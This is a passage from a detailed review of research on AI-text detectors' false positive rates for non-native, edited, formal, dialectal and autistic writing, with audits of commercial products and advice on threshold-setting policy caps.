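The small sample of 91 essays, which critics often mention, hardly affects the headline result. If one detector flags 61% of 91 essays, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even the low end is far above 5%. A more serious limitation is that the essays came from one forum in one country, and their writers were preparing for a particular exam. The results may not carry over to a Nigerian doctoral student or a German exchange student.

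The comparison group is a bigger problem, because the two sets of writers differed in age, schooling and task as well as first language. Exam candidates often rehearse a standard structure, while an eighth-grader writing for a class may not. Some of the gap that Liang and colleagues attributed to language could therefore have come from the exam.

Kirichenko's *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. A rigid assignment limits the choice of wording, editorial rules standardize the structure, and a template dictates the formatting. Kirichenko argues that all of these make a text more like what people expect from a machine, whoever wrote it.

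The experiment varied the task while keeping the author the same. Models from four families wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, each in three versions ranging from a neutral technical specification to instructions to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko scored the results with four methods: a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier, a predictability measure and another AI model acting as judge. Although a machine wrote every text, changing the version of the task shifted the scores from all four methods. The judge's scores moved in the opposite direction from the other three.

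Kirichenko tested no identified non-native writers, so the experiment can't show how much of the 2023 gap came from exam conditions. It also concerns Russian, and its main comparison uses machine text. But it does show that changing the task can change a score even when the origin of the text stays the same. Comparing exam candidates with schoolchildren therefore doesn't isolate the effect of language.

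The vocabulary experiment limits how much the exam can explain, because the flag rate fell by 49 points when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, even though the exam questions were the same. But the two explanations overlap. A candidate with limited time and a university place at stake has good reason to avoid any word that might be wrong. Some of the narrow vocabulary may therefore come from the exam, and the same person might write more freely in a term paper. Separating the two explanations requires comparing native and non-native writers who do the same task under the same conditions.

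### Turnitin's reply

Turnitin was not among the seven detectors. In The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023), Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said the company had trained its detector on writing by multilingual students as well as by English speakers in the US and abroad, so the detector should not have the same bias. The company had not yet published any research to support this.

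Adamson, Turnitin's principal machine learning scientist, later tested the company's detector in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, using essays from three existing collections that Turnitin had not used for training. He divided them by whether English was the writer's first language and by length, with up to 2,000 texts in each of the four groups.

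Emi reports that, in texts of at least 300 words, Turnitin's false positive rate was 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native ones. Both rates were slightly above the company's 1% target, and the difference was not statistically significant. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was wider and both rates were significantly above the target. Turnitin had by then stopped scoring submissions under 300 words, because a check of 800,000 older papers had found too many false flags among the short ones. It also noted that the Stanford essays were all under 150 words, so its product would not have scored them.

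A result can be "not statistically significant" because the test was too small to detect a difference. With 2,000 essays in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.7 percentage points, so Adamson's test could have missed a gap of half a point, but not one anywhere near as large as the 2023 gap.

A better reason for caution is that most of the non-native texts were short persuasive or informative exercises, similar to secondary-school essays. Turnitin acknowledges that it had no comparable public collection of full-length university work, which is what many of its customers check. Another reason is that the product has changed. The release notes in Turnitin's *AI writing detection model* list updates in October 2025 and February 2026. The February update was meant to catch more AI text while keeping the false positive rate low, but the note doesn't break that rate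 down by first language. An overall rate can stay the same while the rate for a minority of writers goes up.

### Essays from the same exam

ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a graduate admissions test, was well placed to make a fairer comparison because native and non-native speakers write essays for its exams on the same questions and under the same supervision. In 2024, Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, and three colleagues published a study examining whether programs that detect ChatGPT's essays in such exams treat non-native speakers unfairly.

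The researchers built their own detectors to separate GRE essays from ChatGPT's answers and did not test any commercial product. Jiang puts the accuracy at close to 100%. Emi describes the detectors as simple programs that used hand-picked features of the text, including perplexity, and says that the researchers examined around 2,000 essays by non-native speakers and found no bias. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, states the conclusion more cautiously, saying that carefully developed detectors are not necessarily biased against non-native speakers. Hao co-wrote the study, so this is not an outside assessment.

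A detector with a fixed perplexity cut-off treats every text below it as suspicious, but one trained on thousands of genuine learner essays can learn how predictable such essays normally are and look for other signs that a machine wrote them. The ETS result suggests that a detector can use perplexity without being biased if its developers train it on the right examples and combine perplexity with other evidence.

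Few universities could reproduce this. Hao explains that detection is easier in standardized tests because the questions are fixed, time is limited and many genuine answers are available. None of these conditions holds for a seminar essay on a topic the student chose. Emi, who has a commercial detector to promote, calls the experiment highly simplified, and he seems right on this point.

### Sixteen detectors on American school essays

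*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested open detectors on a much larger set of student essays than the Stanford researchers had used. The set contained 41,743 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by students whose schools had classified them as English language learners. This is a much closer comparison than the one from 2023, since the English learners and the other students attended school in the same country and wrote the same general kind of essay.

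The researchers ran these essays through 16 publicly available detectors and compared the two groups' average scores. They also measured how well each detector distinguished human essays of this kind from AI-generated ones. The table shows some of the results. A positive number in the last column means that the detector rated English learners' essays as more machine-like on average, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

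| Detector | AUROC | Average score of English learners minus that of other students |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.994 | +0.001 |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | +0.047 |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | +0.010 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (one of two versions) | 0.829 | +0.019 |
| RADAR | 0.706 | −0.006 |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | +0.143 |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.477 | +0.180 |
| Zippy | 0.262 | +0.135 |

Twelve of the 16 detectors gave English learners higher scores on average, and the other four gave them lower ones. Most of the differences were small. Stowe and colleagues counted an effect as meaningful only if it was statistically significant and English-learner status accounted for more than 5% of what their statistical model could explain. Only Ghostbuster, Zippy, and one version each of DeTeCtive and BiScope met both conditions.

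The three detectors with the largest gaps were all inaccurate, and two of them, Zippy and the MAGE version of DeTeCtive, did worse than chance. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, showed almost no gap between the two groups. Across all 16, more accurate detectors tended to be less biased (a correlation of about −0.49), although "bias" here also covers gender, race and family income. Glimpse is a partial exception, as it was very accurate but still gave learners somewhat higher scores.

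The statistical model adjusts for each essay's length and perplexity, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. Liang and colleagues had proposed low perplexity as the reason non-native writers were flagged, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect. The differences in the table are unadjusted, which makes them more relevant to a student, because the detector that checks the student's essay doesn't make these adjustments.

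The averages also hide a difference among English learners. Seven detectors gave significantly higher scores to at least some groups of non-White learners, while only one did so for White learners. Sample size may explain some of that contrast, because there were 9,443 essays by non-White learners and just 1,221 by White learners, and a real difference is harder to confirm in a small group. But "non-native" may also be too broad a category, and a detector may treat a learner whose first language is Spanish differently from one whose first language is Mandarin. Most of the detectors gave higher scores to essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students, whether or not they were English learners.

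### Results that point the other way

In *Who Writes What*, Li and Wan (2025) controlled the writing task more strictly. Their 2,569 writers, nearly all Asian learners of English, answered the same two questions, on part-time jobs and on banning smoking in restaurants. Proficiency affected the accuracy of all ten detectors, but they were not always less accurate for learners. Binoculars, for example, was about 95% accurate for learners at every level and about 90% accurate for native speakers.

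Li and Wan's study doesn't show that Binoculars wrongly flags native speakers more often. They had 12 AI models imitate each writer, so more than nine-tenths of the texts were AI-generated, and a detector's overall accuracy mostly reflects how often it caught the imitations. Only 73 of the writers were native speakers. The study does provide good evidence that proficiency affects how detectors perform, but its evidence about who gets falsely accused is weak.

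The assumption that learners write more predictably may not hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) tested the Stanford claims on Czech texts. Non-native writers' texts did not have lower perplexity than native speakers', and detectors from three families showed no systematic bias. One possible reason is that mistakes raise perplexity even when the vocabulary is simple, and Czech has many word endings for learners to get wrong. If so, the Czech result may not apply to English.

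*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) examined academic manuscripts by a single second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. It looked for five features: low perplexity, low burstiness, formulaic phrases, consistent formality and a limited range of words. A simulated detector, which measured how common these features were, flagged 62% of the manuscripts. At first sight, this seems to confirm the Stanford figure. A stricter detector, which required at least three features to occur together, flagged 38%.

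The resemblance to 61% is a coincidence. The researchers chose this author because of the earlier flags, had no native-speaking author for comparison, and built the simulated detectors themselves. They state that their findings do not establish equivalence with commercial products. The case study is more useful as a description of how a flag can come about. Academic writing rewards set phrases and a steady formal tone, and a second-language author who has learned those conventions well may follow them more consistently than a native speaker would. Detectors built on predictability could then penalize the author for having learned the genre. (The manuscripts that Park and colleagues ran through 13 open detectors were also by non-native academics, but their experiment was about editing.)

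### What is known about the commercial detectors

Pangram has published the lowest false positive rates for non-native writers. Emi ran the detector on 25,021 texts from four collections of learner English, which the company had kept out of its training data. It wrongly flagged 8 of them, or 0.032%. On the texts of 300 words or more that Turnitin used in its test, Pangram's rate was 0.02% for non-native writers and zero for native ones.

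Pangram also flagged none of the 91 Stanford essays. GPTZero, one of the seven detectors tested in 2023, now reports flagging 1.1% of them (one essay) and labeling another 6.6% as possible AI content. These results show a real change, but 91 essays are too few to measure a low error rate precisely. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of such essays would still have about a 40% chance of flagging none of the 91. Emi makes much the same point and prefers the larger collections for that reason.

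His account of how Pangram achieved this is plausible. The training data includes writing by non-native speakers, informal posts and reviews, and English text from websites with foreign domains. To generate the AI examples, the company sometimes asks models to write "in the style of a nonnative English speaker." Simple vocabulary then appears under both labels, so the classifier can't use it to tell them apart. Hard-negative mining adds the learner texts that the classifier still gets wrong.

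At the end of 2026, whether non-native writers are still flagged more often depends on the product. Among the open detectors, Ghostbuster, Zippy and the MAGE version of DeTeCtive showed a clear gap in Stowe and colleagues' test, while Desklib, Binoculars and most of the others showed a small one or none. Turnitin and Pangram report no significant gap for texts of 300 words or more, and GPTZero reports a low error rate on the Stanford essays. These are the companies' own figures, and nobody else appears to have published a large test of their current versions on writers known to be non-native. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* comes close. It independently confirmed low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on real applicants' essays, but it breaks those rates down by year, not by first language.

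People still cite the Stanford figure as if it described every detector on the market. Do (August 2026) uses it to support the claim that international students are the group "these tools misread most." HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) describes a complaint that the OIA, the student ombudsman, partly upheld. One reason was that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The university should have considered it. HEPI adds that a substantial body of research shows this, but the Stanford study it cites did not include Turnitin.

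### When the AI only helped with the English

In 2023, running honest essays through ChatGPT made them much less likely to be flagged. Liang and colleagues noted the irony that non-native writers might have to use AI to enrich their vocabulary to avoid a false flag. With newer detectors, this would be bad advice. When *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested published abstracts with light AI edits, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them, and GPTZero between 38% and 49%.

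Detector scores also depend on which AI system improved the text. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* compared human-written abstracts after two models had improved them. GPTZero gave the versions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro an average score of 55.5% and those from OpenAI's o1 19.8%. Two students could ask for the same kind of help with their English and get very different scores.

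A flag on an AI-edited text is not strictly a false positive, because an AI system chose some of the words. But many courses allow students to use AI for translation or grammar, and Emi acknowledges that non-native students are more likely to use it. A detector can therefore flag non-native students more often even if it treats both groups' unaided writing equally. Suppose it never flags an unaided essay and flags half of AI-polished essays. If 40% of non-native students and 10% of native students use AI for permitted polishing, the detector will flag 20% of the first group and 5% of the second, and none of those students will have broken a rule.

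## What editing, formality and autism do to a score

Researchers paid human editors to fix their English long before ChatGPT could do it, and few journals or universities object. A good editor removes mistakes and awkward phrasing, but the new words still come from a person. A detector that responded only to whether a person or a machine wrote the text would therefore give the edited version about the same score as the original.

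### The same document before and after editing

Park and colleagues tested this on 135,389 documents that non-native authors sent to Wordvice, a commercial editing service, between 2018 and 2025. The company had kept each author's original and the version its native-speaking editor sent back. About half were academic manuscripts and 38% were admissions materials. Most of the rest were business documents, TOEFL writing and translations.

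The exam candidates and schoolchildren in the 2023 experiment differed in more than language. Two versions of one document share their author, topic and argument, so the effect of the editing is a simple subtraction:

change in score = score of edited version − score of original

The editors made moderate changes. In the median document, the characters they deleted and added came to 17.5% of the original length. Average sentence length fell from 24.4 to 23.5 words. Wordvice let its editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, but prohibited AI rewriting.

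The 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022 provide the cleanest evidence. Authors in those years could hardly have used ChatGPT, so any flag on these documents is almost certainly false. The table shows nine of the 13 detectors that Park and colleagues tested.

| Detector | False positive rate before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
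| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |

In a set of 1,000 such documents, polishing would raise the number that Fast-DetectGPT flags from 252 to 316 but lower the number that MAGE flags from 167 to 76.

Heavier editing generally moved the scores further. When Park and colleagues sorted the documents into fifths by the amount of editing, MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited. The average score from a detector based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, fell by 0.009 in the most lightly edited fifth but rose by 0.032 in the most heavily edited. The shifts were therefore probably not just noise. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the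 variation in how much a score changed, so an individual author could not have predicted much from it.

The upward shifts probably occur because mistakes raise perplexity, as they may also have done in the Czech texts. A language model can predict "The results depend on temperature" much more easily than "The results are depending from temperature". An editor who corrects the second version therefore raises its score on a detector that measures predictability. Park and colleagues suggest this explanation but have only correlations to support it.

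It also explains an apparent conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which ChatGPT's richer vocabulary led to fewer flags. Wordvice's editors hardly changed the variety of the vocabulary, and much of their work was correction. Enriching vocabulary and correcting errors can both be called "improving the English", but they can push a perplexity score in opposite directions.

The downward shifts are harder to explain. MAGE and RADAR are trained classifiers, and most of their human examples may have been fluent, which would have made unedited learner English unusual by comparison. But the RoBERTa detector is a trained classifier too, and its scores rose slightly. A detector's family alone is therefore not enough to predict how editing will change its score.

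### Why the rates themselves are less reliable

The directions of the effects that Park and colleagues report deserve more trust than the false positive rates, because they applied a single threshold of 0.5 to every detector's rescaled output. We can work backwards through their formulas to see what that threshold meant for individual detectors.

The log-likelihood detector averages the log probability of each word. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an average of −5, which is a perplexity of e⁵, or about 148. Human writing had a perplexity of roughly 50 in early tests. Those tests used a different set-up, but ordinary prose would normally still be well below 148, so the detector would have flagged nearly any competent paragraph, as it did 99.8% of the originals.

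For Fast-DetectGPT, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a curvature of zero, which is typical of human passages, so this threshold falls in the middle of the human scores. The 25.2% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how Fast-DetectGPT would perform with a sensible threshold.

The formula for Binoculars is also odd because, as printed, it gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio, whereas in the original method a low ratio indicates AI. Unless the researchers had already inverted the ratio, the near-absence of false flags could be an artifact too.

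Park and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates depend on the threshold but say that the before-and-after changes do not. This is true of changes in score but can't be true of changes in flags. The log-rank detector had already flagged every original, so editing could not produce more flags, however much it raised the scores.

With so many documents, almost any shift is statistically significant, even one too small to matter. To judge practical size, the paper uses Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, and only seven of the 13 detectors reached it across all years. BiScope had the largest shift, at −0.45.

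Even *d* is an imperfect guide to what happens to a writer, because it doesn't measure whether the score crosses the threshold that someone is using. Fast-DetectGPT narrowly missed the cut-off with a *d* of 0.18, although editing increased the share of documents it flagged by 4.6 percentage points. The log-rank detector passed with a *d* of 0.24, but its average score moved by only 0.001 and its flags didn't change.

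Some of the paper's figures also conflict. One table gives MAGE's rates for pre-ChatGPT documents as 16.7% before editing and 7.6% after, and another gives 21.9% and 8.9%. For the detector DiVeye, one table shows the rate rising after editing and the other shows it falling. Both tables still show the main contrast, with Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagging more documents after editing and MAGE flagging far fewer.

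One of the three authors works for Wordvice, which benefits if universities believe that a flag may reflect nothing more than good editing. The company benefits less from evidence that its own service can cause flags, which the paper reports plainly. A more serious weakness is that the researchers didn't test any commercial detectors.

Editing had much less effect on documents from 2023 onwards. MAGE's average drop shrank from 0.130 to 0.031. Park and colleagues suggest that recent drafts already resemble polished prose. Some authors may well have run their drafts through AI before sending them to Wordvice, leaving the editors less to correct.

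### Formal and formulaic genres

Formal English alone doesn't seem to be enough to trigger the leading commercial detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and neither product flagged any of them. A sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of about 1%, but it does rule out rates close to those of the worst open detectors. Some authors had presumably used a human editor, so ordinary editing probably doesn't cause many flags from these products either.

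Both products flagged many of the same abstracts after an AI system had rewritten them. The paper calls these rewrites light edits, but the prompt went beyond correcting grammar and asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human-like. The results therefore can't show what happens when an author accepts a few corrections from a spelling or grammar checker.

The paper also found that, among the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, those with more long words and more words from a standard list of academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35. This doesn't show that detectors penalize scholarly language, because the calculation combined the original abstracts with the AI rewrites. If the AI system favored academic words, the correlation would appear even if those words had no effect on the detectors' scores.

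The differences between subjects have a similar problem. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of those in chemistry, and the paper advises readers to expect higher rates outside the sciences. Yet Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If the style of theology caused the flags, Pangram should have flagged at least a few of the older abstracts too. Greater use of AI by recent authors seems a better explanation, though nobody knows how they wrote their abstracts.

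Pangram's low false positive rate on admissions essays also depends on how "mixed" verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that the rate was much higher when these verdicts counted as AI.

Literature reviews summarize one study after another, often in stock phrases. Mikros cites research from 2023 in which detectors were especially likely to flag the literature review sections of human-written papers, and other research that found false positive rates of around 8% for some types of medical journal.

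In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in AI-generated submissions. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) checked whether such papers contained more AI text. They first tried two methods on the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the true share of AI text should have been close to zero.

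A method called Alpha uses the adjectives in a collection of papers to estimate how much of the whole collection's text is AI-written, rather than flagging individual papers. Its estimate was 13.1% for reviews and position papers and 1.9% for other papers. Pangram flagged no papers in either group. Someone who relied on Alpha alone could have concluded that literature reviews had an AI problem before there was one.

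Elazar and Antoniak corrected for this bias with a formula from medical screening. If the method misses no AI text, the formula reduces to

corrected share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

If Alpha's estimate were 30% for both reviews and other papers, the corrected figures would be about 19% for reviews and 29% for the others. The corrected estimates for 2023 to 2025 were 21.4% for reviews and 14.0% for other papers, and Pangram also detected more AI text in reviews. The genre therefore inflated the word-counting method's estimates for reviews, but recent reviews do seem to contain more AI text than other papers.

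The same division appears in Banerjee's patent test, where predictability detectors flagged most of the human-written claims. Formulaic writing is a serious problem for methods based on typical or predictable words. The evidence that it causes errors in the best trained classifiers is much weaker, at least for academic abstracts.

### Slang, dialect and school grade

Informal English might also affect a score. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) pairs each of about 208,000 human texts, labeled by the writer's background or style of English, with an AI-generated version. The three researchers work for Superhuman, which makes the writing assistant Grammarly. They tested four open detectors: Desklib, RADAR, E5 and ZipPy. The paper gives the share of human texts that each detector correctly recognized, and subtracting this from 100% gives the false positive rate.

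Desklib wrongly flagged 80% of texts in African American English, 74% in Singlish (a variety spoken in Singapore) and 65% in standard American English. The gap is worrying, but a detector that flags two-thirds of the standard texts is practically useless on this material. The high error rates are probably due to the texts' short length, since many were tweets or phone messages. ZipPy flagged no more than 2% of the human texts in any of the three varieties, but it also missed virtually all of the AI versions.

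The evidence on formality is inconsistent. Basu and colleagues used short texts in Gen Z slang and their equivalents in standard English. They report that Desklib flagged 88% of the human texts in slang and 59% of those in standard English, which suggests that formality protects a writer. But in their figures for the AI versions, Desklib caught 98% of the AI-generated standard texts, and only half of all the standard texts it flagged were AI-generated. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, this is possible only if it also flagged about 98% of the human standard texts, which would make standard English riskier than slang. The benchmark can't show which kind of English is safer until someone resolves the discrepancy.

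The school essays are longer and more informative. Desklib wrongly flagged 11% of essays by eighth-graders and 7% by twelfth-graders, and RADAR wrongly flagged 43% and 27%. If older students write better on average, these detectors flagged the better writers less often. But the assignments may have differed between grades, so the gap may not be due to skill.

In the test by Basu and colleagues, Desklib also flagged 23% of essays by English learners and 15% of those by other students. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier test by Stowe and colleagues, in which Desklib's average scores for the two groups were almost identical. The two tests used different selections of school essays, and Basu and colleagues counted flags at the detector's default threshold instead of comparing average scores. Neither difference obviously explains the eight-point gap, so Desklib's apparent fairness in the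 earlier test now looks less certain.

### Autistic writers

Many people believe that detectors flag autistic writers more often. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes a neurodivergent student who was falsely accused, and suggests that people who write more generically are especially at risk. The University of Minnesota's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* says that studies have shown a bias against neurodivergent students.

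There is little published evidence on whether AI detectors misclassify autistic people's writing. When Chambers and Kelley (2026) set out to test this in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, they found only anecdotes. In one, someone accused an autistic professor of using AI to write emails. In another, two researchers who discuss their own neurodivergence ran a small collection of their own writing through several detectors and found more false flags than the vendors advertised.

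Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 posts from Reddit. Some came from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 general forums where people also tell long personal stories or ask for advice. They kept only one post per user and ran the posts through the detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2.

The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so length might have caused the gap. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to 300 words. The detector still flagged more of the posts from the autism forums, 1.7% against 1.2%.

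In the second test, after adjustment for several features of the text, posts from the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged (25% higher in the first test). Both results were statistically significant, but the absolute difference is small, about five extra flags per 1,000 posts.

Predictability does not explain the gap. Posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity than the others and slightly more variation in sentence length, so a simple perplexity detector should have flagged them a little less often. The common assumption that autistic people write formulaically may also be too simple. Chambers and Kelley point out that clinical descriptions of autistic language include invented words and unusual phrasing as well as repetition and formality.

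Something other than autism could explain the gap. The researchers inferred each writer's group from the forum, without any diagnosis. They tried to remove posts by relatives, for instance by filtering out those with phrases such as "my daughter" near words about autism, but could not catch every case. Some people in the general forums were certainly autistic too. Chambers and Kelley argue that this mixing probably hid part of a larger gap, which would be right if autism caused the difference. But the forums also differ in subject matter, and a detector trained on GPT-2's output might respond to that instead.

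The age of the detector is another limitation. Park and colleagues used a version of the same OpenAI detector at the same threshold of 0.5, and it flagged 93% of their pre-ChatGPT documents, compared with fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts. Formal prose might explain some of the difference, but the two teams may also have set up the detector differently. Either possibility makes it risky to apply a gap of half a percentage point to another kind of writing, let alone another detector.

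Old detectors can still reach the public under new names. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a second, freely available detector and got the same scores to two decimal places. The website was apparently running OpenAI's 2019 model.

Basu and colleagues provide a little evidence on disability in general, but their school data records only whether a student has a disability, not whether the student is autistic. Desklib wrongly flagged 19% of essays by students with a disability and 16% of essays by those without. RADAR's rates were almost the same for the two groups, at 35% and 34%, and ZipPy wrongly flagged disabled students less often, at 74% against 85%. The paper's figures for E5 conflict about which group fared worse.

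Chambers and Kelley recommend a more controlled experiment in which researchers confirm whether each participant is autistic. To make the experiment useful to universities, researchers would also have to give autistic and non-autistic students the same assignment and run their work through current commercial detectors.

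## How often detectors err and what a flag proves

In two audits, researchers who do not sell AI detectors tested current commercial detectors on ordinary human writing, though neither audit included work by autistic students. Most published figures for these products come from the companies that sell them. The best detectors had low false positive rates in both audits. A low rate means that few honest writers are flagged, but it doesn't establish how likely a flagged writer is to be honest.

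### Two audits of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from public datasets: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, at roughly the same length. The researchers ran everything through three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output. The table gives the false positive rates.

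| Type of writing | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% | 30.6% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% | 51.8% |
| Blog posts | 0% | 0.50% | 0% | 64.9% |
| News articles | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% | 77.8% |
| Novels | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 53.2% |
| Résumés | 0% | 0% | 0.13% | 69.1% |

The commercial detectors' rates exceeded 1% only on the reviews, which averaged about 80 words for Amazon and 133 for restaurants. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's rate reached 2.5% in one genre and GPTZero's 3.3%. These figures are a concern for a university that checks short exam answers, but there is little reason to worry about them when checking long essays.

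Jabarian and Imas gave the detectors an advantage in their audit by choosing each threshold on the same passages they then used to count errors. A university has to choose its threshold before it knows which essays are AI-generated. They also tried fixed thresholds, which are closer to what a customer would experience. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.11% and GPTZero 0.71%, while RoBERTa flagged 95%. The commercial products' false positive rates therefore stayed low without tuning, but Originality.ai missed many more AI-generated passages. With tuned thresholds it missed less than 5% of Claude Opus 4's passages in every genre, but at 0.5 it missed 37% of them.

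Epoch AI avoided tuning altogether by taking each product's own default verdict. Its 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from 99 established writers who had published them before 2022. A third were blog posts, a third fiction and a third scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction, so it wrongly flagged about one fiction passage in ten. In the earlier audit it had flagged only one novel excerpt in 400. The novels there dated from before 2000 and the excerpts were about twice as long, which may explain part of the gap, and the product may also have changed. (When AI text imitated a particular author's style, the three products missed between 10% and 18% of it.)

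### What a clean result leaves open

A detector that flags none of 495 human passages could still have a false positive rate above zero. If the true rate is r and the errors are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − r)^495

If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of this result would be about 5%, so statisticians would usually say that the test rules out only rates above about 0.6%. At Jisc's hypothetical university, a rate of 0.6% could still mean nearly 2,900 false flags a year.

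The calculation treats the 495 passages as independent tests, but Epoch AI acknowledges that they are not fully independent because each writer supplied five. If a detector always gave all five of a writer's passages the same result, the sample would amount to only 99 independent tests and the limit would rise to about 3%. The real limit probably lies between the two figures.

Neither audit sampled student essays, identified non-native writers or included Turnitin, whose detector many universities already have. Published writing may also be unusually easy for detectors to recognize as human, because a company could have trained its detector on some of the same public passages.

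*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* fills part of this gap with unpublished essays from applicants to an American master's program in public policy. Among essays from 2020 to 2022, Pangram gave a plain "AI" verdict to no more than 0.1% in any year, and GPTZero did so with high confidence for between 0.1% and 0.3%. The paper also reports no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS, another English exam, although it doesn't print separate rates for them. This is encouraging for non-native writers, but applicants to a competitive graduate program probably write better English than many first-year students, and they had months to prepare their essays.

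In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 web pages archived before 2022, and it flagged two. The company, Pangram, supplied free credits for the project but had no say in the research.

The same project shows that a detector's error rate can rise on unfamiliar material. Visokay and colleagues also used an open Pangram model, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts in a standard English collection. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, so the researchers suspect that page templates set off the detector more than the prose did. An advertised rate of 1% applies to texts like those the vendor used to measure it, so a university has to check whether the rate holds for its own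 students' essays.

### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then derive the detector's threshold from it, as Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* explains. The usual practice is to pick a threshold first and accept whatever error rate follows.

Suppose a university scores 2,000 essays written before ChatGPT and caps false positives at 0.5%. No more than 10 of those essays may score above the threshold, so the university sets the threshold at the 11th-highest score. It doesn't need to know what the scores mean or how the vendor calculates them. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing on every detector, but the university can compare products fairly by applying the same cap to each. The best product is the one that misses the least AI text under that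 cap.

The next table shows the false negative rates that Jabarian and Imas found under four caps. Each range covers the four AI models.

| Policy cap | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0–2.1% | 7.5–51.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% | 99.7–99.9% |
| 1% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% | 99.5–99.8% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 96.8–98.3% |

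GPTZero gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 left its false positive rate at 0.71%. Getting below 0.5% required a threshold above its highest scores, and then it flagged nothing. With about five fewer false positives, it would have met a 0.5% cap and still caught nearly all of the AI text. Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram satisfies that cap without losing accuracy. This is true of their sample, but it exaggerates the difference between Pangram and GPTZero.

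The strictest cap is also a problem because it allows one false flag in 10,000, and the audit had only 1,992 human passages, so a single error exceeds it. Pangram and Originality.ai each wrongly flagged 0.05% of the human passages under this cap, or about one passage.

To check roughly whether a detector's false positive rate is below a cap, an institution can divide 3 by the cap. The result is the number of honest texts the detector must pass without error, which is 600 for a cap of 0.5% and 30,000 for a cap of 0.01%. Many universities have that many archived essays from before ChatGPT, though students and subjects change over time. Detectors and AI models change too, so Jabarian and Imas call for regular public audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks.

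### How many flagged writers are honest

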